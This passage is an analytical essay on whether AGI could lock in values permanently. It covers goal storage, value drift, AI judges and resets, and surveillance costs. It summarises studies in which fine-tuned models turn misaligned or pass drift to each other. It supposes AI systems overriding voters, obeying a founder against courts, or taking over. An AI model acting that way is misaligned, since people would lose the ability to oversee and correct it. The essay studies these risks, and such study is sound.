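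That figure depends heavily on replacing lost copies promptly. If a war stopped all replacements for a year, each site would have a 31% chance of losing its copy, and there would be a 0.3% chance of losing all five. One such year every million years would give a 93% chance of losing everything within a billion years. A single ten-year interruption would carry an 88% chance of losing all five copies. Finnveden thinks a loss rate of 0.1% a day is probably an overestimate for careful archivists, but a war might also make losses more common.

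The hardware also needs maintenance. A hard drive left on a shelf for long enough loses its magnetism, and no error-correcting code can recover the data once all of it is gone. Finnveden therefore assumes that people or machines keep moving the data to new drives. This requires electricity, factories and someone to run them, so the goal survives only if an industrial society does. Most of the theory doesn't cover permanent damage like this either. Gács assumes that a faulty part works normally again at the next step, and he says that permanent failures may matter more in practice.

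Keeping copies far apart doesn't protect them from software flaws. If all five sites run the same repair program, a bug that makes it erase files on a particular date will erase them everywhere. The winner could have separate teams write different programs, install updates at one site at a time and keep some copies offline. But archivists can't check offline copies as often, and the example of yearly and century-long gaps shows how much harm infrequent checks can do.

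A saboteur is more dangerous than a cosmic ray because a saboteur can choose which bits to change. The chance that six out of eleven copies of a given bit fail at random in one year is less than one in 10³³. But someone with access to six copies could change the same sentence in all of them, and the repair program would then change the other five to match. It would be even easier to change the original before anyone copied it, and every later repair would preserve that change.

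### Who may change the master copy

The winner could try to prevent this with digital signatures, so that a site rejects any change that isn't signed with the right secret key. But anyone who has the key can rewrite the goal, and error correction will spread the new version as reliably as it protected the old one.

Suppose seven people each hold a key, and at least four must agree to a change. Each has an independent 1% chance per year of being bribed, threatened or tricked, and the winner replaces anyone compromised at the end of the year. The chance that at least four are compromised in the same year is then about one in three million. That would be excellent security for a bank, but over a billion years at least four would be compromised together more than 300 times on average. The seven might also conspire, and then their failures wouldn't be independent.

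The winner could instead forbid all changes and destroy the keys. This would protect the goal from anyone who might steal the keys, but it would also make the founders' mistakes permanent. Someone would still have to update the programs around the file whenever the hardware changed. An engineer who can replace the program that translates the constitution for the AI can change the constitution's effect without editing its text.

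### Attempts to make storage fail

Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, accepts the claim that AI systems could preserve values almost perfectly, but didn't test it with new calculations or experiments. As evidence, the group mentions that operating systems behave consistently when their hardware changes. This is a weak comparison for a billion years, because operating systems need frequent updates from their maintainers.

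Formation Research instead asks how people could weaken a lock-in they don't want. One idea is to add random noise to an AI system's weights while it runs, so that its behaviour changes over time. The group recognises that this would probably make the system worse at everything. Noise that made an AI dictator worse at controlling people would also make a self-driving car less reliable. An archive with eleven copies would also remove the noise at the next repair, unless the noise had changed most of the copies in the same way.

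Formation Research also proposes limited lifespans and regular restarts, which might interrupt an AI system's control and return its goals to an earlier version that no longer fits the world. But Finnveden and colleagues recommend regular resets for the opposite reason, to return an AI system to its original goal. A restart would give opponents an opportunity only if no other copies kept control in the meantime. Formation Research acknowledges that its built-in restarts also wouldn't work on a system that could rewrite its own design.

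### Intact files and ignored goals

Some critics in online debates object that error correction at one level of a computer doesn't fix errors at the next. A checksum can confirm that a program was copied without errors, even if the program is a virus. Eleven identical copies of an AI system's weights may all contain the same hidden flaw, and all eleven would then vote for the same bad answer. Accurate storage is therefore no evidence that the system will behave well, though this doesn't show that it will behave badly.

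Even identical copies can behave differently if they receive different information, and a system that keeps learning will have different weights from the archived version. The winner can always restore the archived version, but it will then have to operate in a world it has no information about.

Someone with power also has to obey the file. The Soviet constitution of 1936 guaranteed freedom of speech, of the press and of assembly. Stalin's government printed those guarantees accurately and in enormous numbers, but in the purges of the next two years it still persecuted people who relied on them.

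## Whether a stored goal keeps its meaning as AI systems learn

Stalin's government deliberately ignored its constitution, but an AI system that sincerely tries to follow a stored goal can still apply it in ways the people who wrote it would have rejected. Error correction keeps the file intact and the program running correctly, but Finnveden and colleagues point out that it doesn't prevent changes that come from correctly processing new information. An AI system that runs a country has to learn who lives there, how people evade its laws and what new inventions can do. Learning any of this might change the system's goals, which is called value drift.

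How likely that is depends on where the system stores the goal. An AGI might have an explicit utility function, a formula that gives every possible outcome a score. Learning would then change only its predictions about how to get a high score, and the winner could store the formula like any other file. Human values seem instead to consist of many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, so an experience that changes some of these can change the values too. Today's language models are closer to humans in this respect, because the same weights store both their knowledge and their dispositions.

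### When the concepts change

Even a goal stored as a separate formula has to refer to things in the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes what happens when an agent replaces its model of the world, or ontology, and its goal is no longer well defined in the new one. In one example, an agent that knows classical physics has to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not contain them at all. The stored goal is unchanged, but the agent can't tell which states of the world satisfy it.

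de Blanc suggests translating the new model into the old one. If *U* scores the states of the old model, and φ matches each new state to one or more old states, the agent can score a new state *s* by working out *U*(φ(*s*)). A program searches for the φ that makes the two models' predictions agree as closely as possible. He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right end. When the agent learns that there are five cells, the program matches the new right end to the old one, and the agent still goes there.

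The middle cell is harder to match, and the program split it about evenly between the old second and third cells. If the agent's goal had been to stay in the left half of the corridor, it would now score the middle cell at about 0.5, even though its programmers never considered a middle cell. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for a certain class of models and would take too much computation for large ones. An agent could avoid translating its goal if the goal referred only to its own inputs, such as a reward signal, but it might then manipulate the signal instead of changing the world.

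### An AGI that enforces a constitution

MacAskill's essay for Forethought describes how a dominant power could try to make a constitution permanent by aligning an AGI to understand it and to have the goal of enforcing it. The AGI could run the country itself, or the military and police robots could obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes. As the working AGIs learn and their weights change, the government would reload the original AGI from storage to check whether they still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and asking them what the US Constitution means.

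Suppose the constitution gives every adult citizen one vote. Two centuries later, people can copy their minds into computers, and a rich woman in a country of 10 million voters makes 11 million copies of herself. Each copy remembers growing up there and paying taxes. If the copies are citizens, she can win every election. If they aren't, a man who moves his mind into a computer because his body is dying loses his vote. When its drafters wrote "citizen", every person had one body and one life, so they had no reason to say whether citizenship belonged to the body or the life.

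The original AGI hasn't drifted, but it also has no information about copied minds, so it would need a briefing. As with a founder's emulation, its answer might depend on whether the briefing starts with the dying man or with the 11 million votes. Finnveden and colleagues accept that information a judge needs could introduce drift or ambiguity. They also say that whether a change counts as drift or as a proper response to new facts depends on the goal.

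They suggest three warning signs. A ruling might plainly contradict values the original had stated. A less-informed copy might hear an honest summary of the ruling and be sure that it breaks a rule. Or the ruling might depend on something irrelevant, such as the order in which the judge heard the arguments. To catch this last problem, the government could reload many copies of the original, brief each one differently, and let them compare their conclusions. Some of the copies could also advise on how to brief the others.

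### Resets and supervisors

Judges like these would decide only the hard cases, while other AI systems did the daily work. A robot that checks passports needs little background, so it could start every morning from the same well-tested state. An AI engineer that spends three years designing a power station couldn't be reset daily, because it needs to remember its earlier work. Finnveden and colleagues propose that copies with much less exposure to the project should approve each new design. These supervisors might not understand every detail, but they could block anything catastrophic. If they could read the engineer's internal computations, they might also notice a change in its goals without hearing the argument that caused it.

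Finnveden and colleagues would probably have one central source interpret a complicated goal. Police robots, for example, would have the simpler aim of doing what the interpreter intends, and would ask when unsure, rather than each deciding whether copied minds are citizens. This prevents different parts of the state from applying different constitutions, but a mistake by the interpreter would affect all of them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest using several interpreters that settle their disagreements before anyone acts on a ruling.

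Whether supervisors notice a change in the goal depends heavily on which earlier version they compare each new AGI with. If each year's AGI approves a successor that disagrees with it in only 1% of cases, the AGI in power after 100 years could disagree with the original in every case, even though every successor passed its check. Comparing each successor with the original would reveal this, but the more the world has changed, the more someone has to teach the original before it can judge.

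### Why a majority can be wrong

Finnveden and colleagues recommend majority votes to remove drift that is effectively random. Suppose 101 copies of the original judge rule on the copied minds, and each has an independent 5% chance of departing from what the constitution's authors would have wanted. As with stored bits, the majority is wrong only if at least 51 copies are wrong, which has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻³⁹.

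Suppose there is also a 1% chance that all the copies share a flaw. For example, their training might have taught them to associate citizenship with having a human body.

| Judges | Chance of a wrong majority, independent errors only | Chance with the shared flaw added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.0595 |
| 11 | 0.000006 | 0.010006 |
| 101 | 7 × 10⁻³⁹ | 0.01 |

A court of a million judges would still be wrong 1% of the time if there were a 1% chance that they all made the same error. Over 100 independent cases, it would have a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong.

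Briefing the copies differently helps if the order of the arguments misleads them, because copies that get the arguments in different orders then make different mistakes. It doesn't help if the copies inherited a flaw from the original, or if every honest briefing contains the fact that misleads them.

Current language models share many of their mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked ten AI judges, made from five models with two styles of prompt each, to choose the better of two answers. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21. If *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges, or about 3.5 for these ten. At the same correlation, 101 judges would be equivalent to 4.6 independent ones, and no number of judges would be equivalent to more than 4.8. This measures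 information and doesn't directly predict how often the majority is right. Even three leading models from different companies, each right 91–93% of the time, all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

Legal questions show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but it was impossible to tell which one from the vote.

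A court of copies would probably do worse, since its members have even more in common. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.36–0.39 between two judges that differed only in the random seed used to train them, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Mixing strong and weak models roughly doubled the independent information on one test. The government could therefore appoint several different AI systems as judges, but it would have to teach each of them the constitution separately, and they might disagree about it from the start.

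### How language models' behaviour shifts

Training a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to code. The original model never gave a misaligned answer, but the retrained one gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, for example claiming that AI should enslave humans. With the more recent GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code in examples in which the user asked for the flaws, such as to teach a class.

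These examples were deliberately bad, and a careful government would avoid them, but milder training also affects alignment. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) measured 15 aspects of alignment after models learned ordinary tasks. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers, caused the largest changes. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers caused much smaller but nonzero changes.

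Drift can also pass from one copy to another. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) had a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 write lists of numbers, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on the lists, and about 10% of its answers were misaligned. Such transfer generally happened only when the model that wrote the data and the model trained on it came from the same base model. In a related experiment on harmless preferences, showing a model the lists without training it on them had no effect. An unchanged supervisor could therefore probably read a drifted copy's work without acquiring its drift this way, but training new copies on that work would be dangerous even after careful filtering.

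A model's behaviour can change even if its weights don't. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let a coding agent collect lessons from three rounds of programming tasks. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had these lessons, and 54.4% with them. A reset that erased the lessons would undo this kind of drift, but it would also remove any that were useful.

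Experiments on reading and debate are more directly relevant to the rebooted judge. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked again. After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5's stated views on moral and safety questions had shifted in 54.7% of cases. Grok 4's views on political questions shifted in 27.2% of cases after it read long texts. The shifts were smaller when the models did their own research, at only 1.7% for GPT-5. Some of these changes may have been reasonable, because a good argument should sometimes change a judge's mind. But a government that controls the judge's briefing might be able to get the ruling it wants even if the judge's weights are exactly as the founders left them.

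The subject of a conversation can also shift a model's character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tracked the internal activity of three models in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their usual helpful character when coding, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI and self-awareness. An AI judge deciding whether copied minds are citizens would be having a conversation much like the philosophical ones. Each shift depended mainly on the latest message and much less on the model's earlier state, so it looks more like a reaction to the topic than slow, cumulative drift. Lu and colleagues limited the shifts by keeping the internal activity within its normal range, which cut harmful responses to manipulative prompts by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on four tests of ability.

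Letting the judges deliberate among themselves may create new problems. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which an older model, LLaMA-2-70B, drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

Newer models are better at keeping to an assigned goal. *Technical Report* (2025) introduced a test in which agents managed a stock portfolio, and all of them tended to drift from their goal under pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, which had to maximise profits while messages urged them to reduce emissions instead. They showed practically no drift over 30 steps. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, several continued in its direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. An AI official that has just been reset could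 pick up drift in the same way when it reads its predecessor's files.

Replacing a drifted system is safer than repairing it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a model whose misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7% after training on risky financial advice. Adjusting its internal activity with a signal taken from the original model lowered the rate only to 20.8%, whereas reloading the original would have returned it to zero. Repair worked better in another model, where researchers eliminated misalignment by removing a single direction in its internal activity, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). But further training can hide the problem. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues found that later harmless training made misaligned models pass general tests, though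 the models still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the original bad examples.

These experiments tested models weaker than AGI over short periods. Many were designed to cause drift, and none were designed to preserve a goal for as long as possible with all the available safeguards. They therefore don't show how much an AGI would drift in a century. They do suggest that a government should keep the original weights, retest its systems on subjects far from their latest training, and avoid treating agreement among copies as proof that the copies are right.

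### The price of standing still

A government could also reduce drift by letting its systems learn less. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of how language models can keep learning, describes training that minimises roughly this quantity:

*L* + λ*R*

Here *L* measures how badly the system does what people want now, *R* measures how far it has moved from earlier aligned versions, and λ is the weight given to *R*. If both penalties grow with the square of the distance, a system with λ = 9 moves a tenth of the way from its old behaviour to the behaviour people want now.

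If every update compares the system with the version just before it, ten updates take it 65% of the way to the new behaviour (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Comparing it with the original instead keeps it at 10%, however often the government repeats the training. This limit is good if the new behaviour is corruption but bad if it is the right way to stop a new kind of cyberattack, and the formula gives the same result in both cases.

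Some methods preserve alignment while giving up less learning. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) presents one that reduces drift by choosing training examples that disturb the model less, but it takes 51% more computation. A state that already rules the world could easily spare that computation, but a lab with a seven-week lead might not be able to.

Finnveden and colleagues also consider much stricter measures. If an argument keeps making judges disagree, the institution could train weak AI systems to recognise the argument and keep it away from everyone else. It could also ban whole areas of philosophy, or stop technological progress so that no unfamiliar cases arise. In the example, the government could avoid ruling on copied minds by banning the technology that makes them. The constitution would keep its old meaning, but the dying man would die without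 being copied.

A ban like this has to cover everyone who could raise the question again, including other countries. It also removes knowledge the government may need. Without research on copied minds, for example, the government might not recognise an illegal copy. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. This is easier to believe of an institution willing to stagnate than of one that has to keep inventing things to stay in power.

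MacAskill describes another way to resist change, which is to adopt a preference along with a desire to keep it. A person might choose to want to obey a religious teacher and also to want to keep that preference. An AGI could be similarly attached to its constitution and refuse any training that might weaken that attachment. But this wouldn't settle what the constitution means. If the teacher made two copies of himself and they gave different orders, the follower would still want to obey him but wouldn't know which orders to follow.

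### If all reflection leads to the same place

Reflection might lead AI systems to converge rather than change unpredictably. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, AI systems that think about ethics for long enough might reach the same conclusions, whatever values they started with. Finnveden and colleagues also mention evidential cooperation in large worlds. This is the idea that if agents reason alike but have different goals and are too far apart to communicate, each should treat its own choices as evidence of what the others will do. They might then all act on a similar compromise between their goals.

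Finnveden and colleagues don't rule this out, and they accept that it would make part of their claim false. Only institutions that refused to investigate philosophical questions could then preserve whatever values they liked. A founder who wanted the state to honour her family forever would have to forbid her AGI from seriously investigating whether the family deserved it.

Moral realism alone wouldn't produce this result, because the AGI would also have to care about the moral truths it discovered. A system built only to honour the family could conclude that doing so was wrong and carry on anyway. Agreement among today's models also isn't good evidence that they are converging on moral truth. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models also agree more often on wrong answers, so similar training could explain similar moral views.

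Whether convergence would defeat the founder also depends on what she asked for. If she told the AGI to honour her family, it would fail her by stopping. But if she told it to do whatever she would want after thinking for a thousand years, it might stop honouring her family and still be following her instructions.

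## Ruling without human supporters

Even a perfectly preserved goal has no effect until someone carries it out. Rulers have always needed soldiers to fight, officials to collect taxes and workers to run the economy, and any of them could refuse. In late 1978, striking oil workers cut off much of the Iranian government's income, and the Shah fled the country the following January.

### Why rulers have needed supporters

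Selectorate theory tries to explain whose refusal to support a ruler matters. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) defines the selectorate as everyone who has a chance of becoming one of the ruler's essential supporters. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate that currently keeps the ruler in power. If its members defect to a rival and the ruler can't quickly replace them, the ruler falls. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq, every adult could vote, but the winning coalition consisted of his close relatives and the Republican Guard.

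Two of the theory's authors summarised it in a talk for Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022). A ruler has to pay the coalition just enough that its members wouldn't be better off with a rival. Suppose a dictator has $1 billion a year to hand out, needs 1,000 supporters and can choose them from a million people. A rival could promise each supporter $1 million a year. But the rival also needs only 1,000 of the million, so an ordinary defector has a one in 1,000 chance of a place, and the promise is worth about $1,000 a year on average. The dictator can keep all his supporters for a little over $1 million a year and spend the other $999 million as he likes. (This ignores the loot a rival can offer on the day of the coup.)

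Such loyalty lasts only while supporters expect the ruler to survive and fear that his successor won't need them. On 28 January 2011, protesters overwhelmed the Egyptian police, and President Hosni Mubarak sent in the army. Three days later, the army announced that it would not use force against the protesters. Mubarak resigned on 11 February after nearly 30 years in power, and a council of generals took over. The generals had little reason to fear exclusion, because any new government would have needed the army.

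According to the talk at Harvard Growth Lab, a model based on the theory and using data from 2009 put Egypt's risk of a coup in 2011 far above the global average. This is weaker evidence than a forecast published in 2009 would have been, because the speakers already knew the outcome.

*Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a critique of the theory, doubts that "selectorate" and "winning coalition" are useful concepts in autocracies that have no meaningful formal rules for changing rulers. No rule specified how many Egyptian generals Mubarak needed, for example. This makes it hard to predict when a regime will fall, but the argument about AI only requires that every ruler so far has needed some supporters.

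### When AI does the work

Finnveden and colleagues point out that many coups succeed because essential supporters launch them or stand aside, as Egypt's army did. If AI systems that share the ruler's goal did all the supporters' work, nobody would be able to do either. (Whether the systems would obey is a separate problem.) Rebels might still overthrow a regime whose supporters all stayed loyal, but they would have to defeat its forces.

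In the example above, automation would reduce the winning coalition from 1,000 people to none. This would matter mainly because nobody could betray the dictator. He would save little money, since he was paying his supporters only about $1 million.

His subjects might lose much more. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that leaders provide public goods, such as education and the rule of law, when they need too many supporters to bribe individually. A ruler who needs no supporters lacks this reason to provide them. He might still build schools because he values education, or because the constitution his AI systems enforce requires it.

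A ruler could do without human supporters only if automation were nearly complete. Suppose AI did everything except repair the machines that make its chips, and only 500 engineers knew how to do that. Those engineers would be the winning coalition, because the ruler couldn't replace them if they went on strike. If any of ten million people could learn the job in a month, a strike would be only a nuisance.

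### Why rebels would fail

Finnveden and colleagues argue that no human or rival AI system on Earth could overthrow what they call a dominant institution. Such an institution has uncontested military and economic power, can produce any number of reliably aligned AI systems, and tries to keep its power for as long as possible. Since its own systems can do every task it needs, people can't overthrow it by refusing to work. They would have to do something harmful, and the institution can run enough AI systems to watch for that.

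A serious plot would also need many steps. If it takes ten steps and the watchers have an independent 50% chance of noticing each one, the plotters have about a one in 1,000 chance of finishing undetected. With twenty steps, the chance is about one in a million. The plotters' chances would be much higher if the watchers shared a blind spot, such as a code that none of them recognised. Even without a shared blind spot, a thousand ten-step plots a year would produce about one success on average. Finnveden and colleagues reply that the institution could learn from every mistake it noticed, so the plotters' chances should fall over time.

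The institution could usually adopt any new invention that rebels might use against it, and with far more resources. Gunpowder and the printing press helped to upset old regimes, but Finnveden and colleagues find it implausible that any technology would favour one faction's values so strongly that a powerless group could overtake a dominant one.

Rival AI systems are harder to monitor than people. The institution may not understand what a much more capable system is doing, so it would have to keep its own AI among the most capable or ban more capable ones. It would also need a large administration, but China's government already governs nearly a fifth of the world's population, and AI systems could do the extra administrative work.

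The institution could still respect its subjects' wishes. For example, it could prevent armed revolts but let people change its policies by voting.

The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours is much more doubtful that a dictator would succeed in making his rule permanent. It roughly estimates the chance of stable totalitarianism over the next century at below 1%. It gives a dictator who has the necessary technology and tries to entrench himself only a 5% chance of success, partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. These estimates don't contradict the argument about a dominant institution, which applies after the rest of the world has lost, but they suggest that gaining dominance may be harder than keeping it.

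80,000 Hours notes that new technology could help resistance movements share information. But sharing information would help them less than it helped past protesters if no human soldiers were left to win over.

### Weapons, escape and ideas

An institution that didn't want to watch everyone could concentrate on a few dangers. Finnveden and colleagues suggest three things it might need to control, though they consider this part of their argument more speculative.

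Weapons matter most. A group defending its own territory against the institution would need a large army, which would be easy to spot. A group trying to destroy the institution would have to destroy all its sites around the world at once, because the institution could rebuild from any that survived. Preventing such an attack might require extensive surveillance, but to survive, any civilisation has to guard against weapons that could destroy it.

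The institution would also need to stop people from leaving without permission. A group that reached an unclaimed part of space could build its own civilisation and come back as a military threat. This would matter less if the institution already controlled all the resources within reach.

The institution might not need to control ideas much. Dictators censor the press partly because a persuasive article could turn soldiers against them. If no article could turn the AI systems against the institution, it could let its subjects complain as much as they liked. But it might have to suppress an argument that made its AI judges drift from their goals, or research into AI systems better than its own. A ban on better AI would be especially hard to maintain if the institution used an old model because it trusted that model's goals, since every competent programmer would then be a possible threat.

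### The cost of watching everyone

The simplest way to control people is to give each of them a full-time AI watcher. No human police force has come close to one watcher per person. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff for 16 million people, or one for every 180, plus a larger number of informants. The regime also had to pay, trust and watch its staff.

Finnveden and colleagues think one AI watcher per person would be far more than an institution needed, but they use it to show that the cost would not be an insurmountable obstacle. In 2022, eight of Nvidia's A100 chips cost about $10 an hour to rent. Together they could perform 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, which is probably at least as many as a human brain. For eight billion people, the annual bill would be:

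8 billion × 8,760 hours × $10 ≈ $701 trillion

World output in 2022 was about $100 trillion, so nobody could have paid this. Nobody could have built the system either, because it would have needed 64 billion chips, which at 400 watts each would have used more than seven times as much electricity as the world generated.

Surveillance would therefore be affordable only with cheaper computing, a richer world or fewer watchers. Each extra dollar on the hourly price adds $70 trillion to the annual bill. Finnveden and colleagues cite estimates that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. If it kept falling at those rates, the same computing would cost between $1.02 and $4.88 an hour in 2026. These are projections rather than market prices, and the price of renting chips can rise when they are scarce.

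| People under surveillance | Price per hour | Cost per year | Compared with world output in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | $10 (2022 price) | $701 trillion | 7 times |
| 8 billion | $4.88 (2026, slow fall) | $342 trillion | 3.4 times |
| 8 billion | $1.02 (2026, fast fall) | $72 trillion | 72% |
| 10 million | $10 (2022 price) | $0.9 trillion | 0.9% |

Even at the lowest 2026 price, watching everyone would leave little money for anything else. The price would have to fall about 700-fold from its 2022 level to bring the cost down to 1% of 2022 world output. That would take about 11 years at the fastest historical rate and 37 years at the slowest. Economic growth could also lower that share. If world output doubled every year for ten years, even the original $701 trillion would be less than 1% of it.

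The institution could start sooner if it watched fewer people closely. It could assign watchers only to the ten million people best able to build a dangerous weapon, but it might leave someone off the list. Or a cheap program could listen to everyone and call in a full watcher 1% of the time. The full watchers would then cost $7 trillion a year at the 2022 price, and plotters would try to avoid triggering them by sounding ordinary. Chip factories, laboratories and launch sites are easier to watch than conversations, and a rebel who wanted advanced weapons would probably need one of them.

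### A population that approves

A regime might not need terror or secret police to control people who would never rebel. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that the subjects of a dictatorship after AGI would be much more likely to approve of it than most people imagine. He says most people picture something like *The Handmaid's Tale*, in which much of the population secretly hates the regime. He expects more approval because someone would have designed the subjects to approve. Most new minds would probably be AI systems, whose makers could choose their preferences. With good enough technology, people could probably choose their biological children's preferences too.

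This wouldn't work on people who were alive when the regime took power. The regime would have to watch them, persuade them, alter their minds or wait for them to die. It would also need to be very sure of its designs. If one person in a million turned out differently than intended, a population of eight billion would include 8,000 potential rebels. They would pose little danger while the regime kept watching the population, but much more if it had stopped because everybody seemed content.

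The designers would also have to decide what citizens should approve of. If a ruler broke the constitution, citizens might turn on him or help him, depending on whether they were more loyal to the constitution or to him. Giving AI citizens the right loyalty is a form of the alignment problem. Giving it to children would require a much better understanding of how genes and upbringing produce political views.

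Designing people to approve of existing values could also preserve those values without a dictator. MacAskill mentions Max Planck's view that science advances as older scientists die and a new generation replaces them. Moral progress may work the same way. If parents could ensure that their children shared their moral views, they might stop that progress.

### Would the ruled evolve?

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller doubts that any regime could permanently rule a species that reproduces. Over tens of thousands of generations, he argues, inherited traits that helped people have more children under the regime would spread. Some of those traits might help people resist or evade it, so the rulers would have to manage a population psychologically different from the one they started with. A ruling family would change too, and within a few generations it might have little in common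 with its founder. Each child inherits a random half of each parent's genes, heirs choose unsuitable partners, and exceptional parents tend to have less exceptional children.

AI rulers might avoid these problems of heredity, but Miller thinks they would face a dilemma. When two groups have a lasting conflict of interest, as predators and prey do, each evolves responses to the other's tricks. If an AI ruler stays fixed, its subjects will eventually find a weakness, and it will be unable to respond. If its values and priorities change fast enough to keep up, it may hold on to power, but it will no longer be the same regime. Miller calls this an intuition and admits that he could easily be wrong.

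The dilemma arises only if the ruler has to change its goals in order to change its methods. An immune system can learn to fight a new virus within weeks while still protecting the same body. Similarly, an AI police force could learn to recognise a new smuggling trick while still enforcing the same constitution. Learning sometimes shifts the goals of today's language models, so this separation isn't guaranteed. That is a reason to use resets and supervisors, which would work equally well whether or not the ruler's subjects evolve.

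Biological evolution is also very slow, whereas an AI ruler could update its methods every day. Animal breeders estimate how much a trait will change in one generation with the equation *R* = *h*²*S*, where *S* is how far the parents differ from the population's average, *h*² is the share of the variation that comes from inherited differences, and *R* is the resulting change in the next generation's average. Suppose half the variation in people's ability to evade surveillance is inherited, and parents score 0.1 standard deviations above average. (About two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.) The population's average then rises by 0.05 standard deviations per generation. At 25 years per generation, it takes 500 years to rise by one standard deviation.

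A million years is 40,000 generations, so Miller is right that people could change enormously. But the regime would have centuries to notice each change. Selection might also favour obedience, because rebels in prison have fewer children, and people who don't rebel still benefit if a rebellion succeeds. A regime that decided who could have children could steer these changes itself.

Miller's argument is stronger when applied to things that reproduce faster than people. Protesters can invent and spread a new tactic within days, and software can copy itself in seconds. Finnveden and colleagues accept that something like a computer virus could probably arise without anyone designing it, but argue that error correction would remove nearly all of the kind of copying mistakes that drive biological evolution, and that testing and resets would deal with most of the rest. These safeguards might work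 for the institution's own systems. But if the institution also let its subjects run millions of AI systems that could modify and copy themselves, its subjects could evolve as quickly as it does.

Miller also asks why a capable AI system would rule people at all. If it wanted their labour, it would probably find a more efficient substitute, just as people may stop raising animals once they can grow meat without them. People would then face extinction rather than permanent oppression. This is a good objection to the idea that an AI system would rule people for their labour, but a system that exists to enforce a human constitution would still need people to rule over.

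Others have replied to Miller that animals' bodies have kept their own cells under control for hundreds of millions of years. But individual animals still die of cancer, and a species survives those deaths because it has many other members, whereas a world regime would have no others to replace it.

### Cyberattacks on a centralised state

Finnveden and colleagues say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about controlling weapons. Some cyberattacks might cause worldwide damage if one institution ran everything, but only local damage if power were spread among many.

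Replacing human soldiers with robots makes this problem worse. Plotters who want to turn an army of a million people have to persuade many of them, and each conversation could expose the plot. If the army is a million robots running the same software, one false update may be enough. The robots could also change sides in seconds, whereas Mubarak's army took three days to announce that it wouldn't fire on the protesters.

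If an attack of this kind had a 1% chance of succeeding each year, it would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a century. The institution could reduce the risk by dividing its forces among five systems with different software and separate update keys. If each system had an independent 1% chance of falling to an attack each year, the chance of losing all five in the same year would be one in ten billion. But the institution would then have to make sure that a single captured system couldn't defeat the other four, and that the five never fought each other over what their orders meant.

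## Whether the AI would stay loyal to its developer

A robot army could turn on its ruler even if nobody hacked it, if its goals differed from his. AI soldiers, watchers and judges can replace human supporters only if somebody can make them loyal and confirm that they are before relying on them.

### Obedience, law, good values and unintended goals

Suppose a lab builds the first superintelligence, and a court orders the lab to hand it over to the government. The lab's founder tells the system to arrest the judges. The system arrests them if it obeys its developer and refuses if it obeys the law. If it has good values of its own, it probably refuses too, but it might also refuse to hand itself over if it distrusted the government. If training gave it goals that nobody intended, it does whatever serves those goals, and it might arrest the judges because one founder would be easier to get rid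 of later than a state.

| What the AI follows | Who ends up in control | What could last |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's orders | The developer | The developer's rule |
| Law or published principles | Whoever can change or interpret them | The law or principles |
| Good values of its own | The people it defers to, or the AI itself | Those values |
| Unintended goals | The AI | The AI's rule |

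The developer could rule permanently only if the AI obeyed it. If the AI obeyed the law instead, the developer would also have to control the law, which is sometimes possible. In March 1933, the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. A police force of law-abiding robots might then have enforced the cabinet's decrees, or it might have judged the vote invalid because the government had arrested the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding.

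An AI with good values could leave important decisions to voters, but it might later conclude that they were making a terrible mistake. If it overruled them and they couldn't remove it, the AI would be in control, however good its reasons were.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by misaligned AI and takeover by the people who control superintelligence as separate dangers. Making AI more obedient reduces the first danger but can increase the second.

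### The case that alignment could be easy enough

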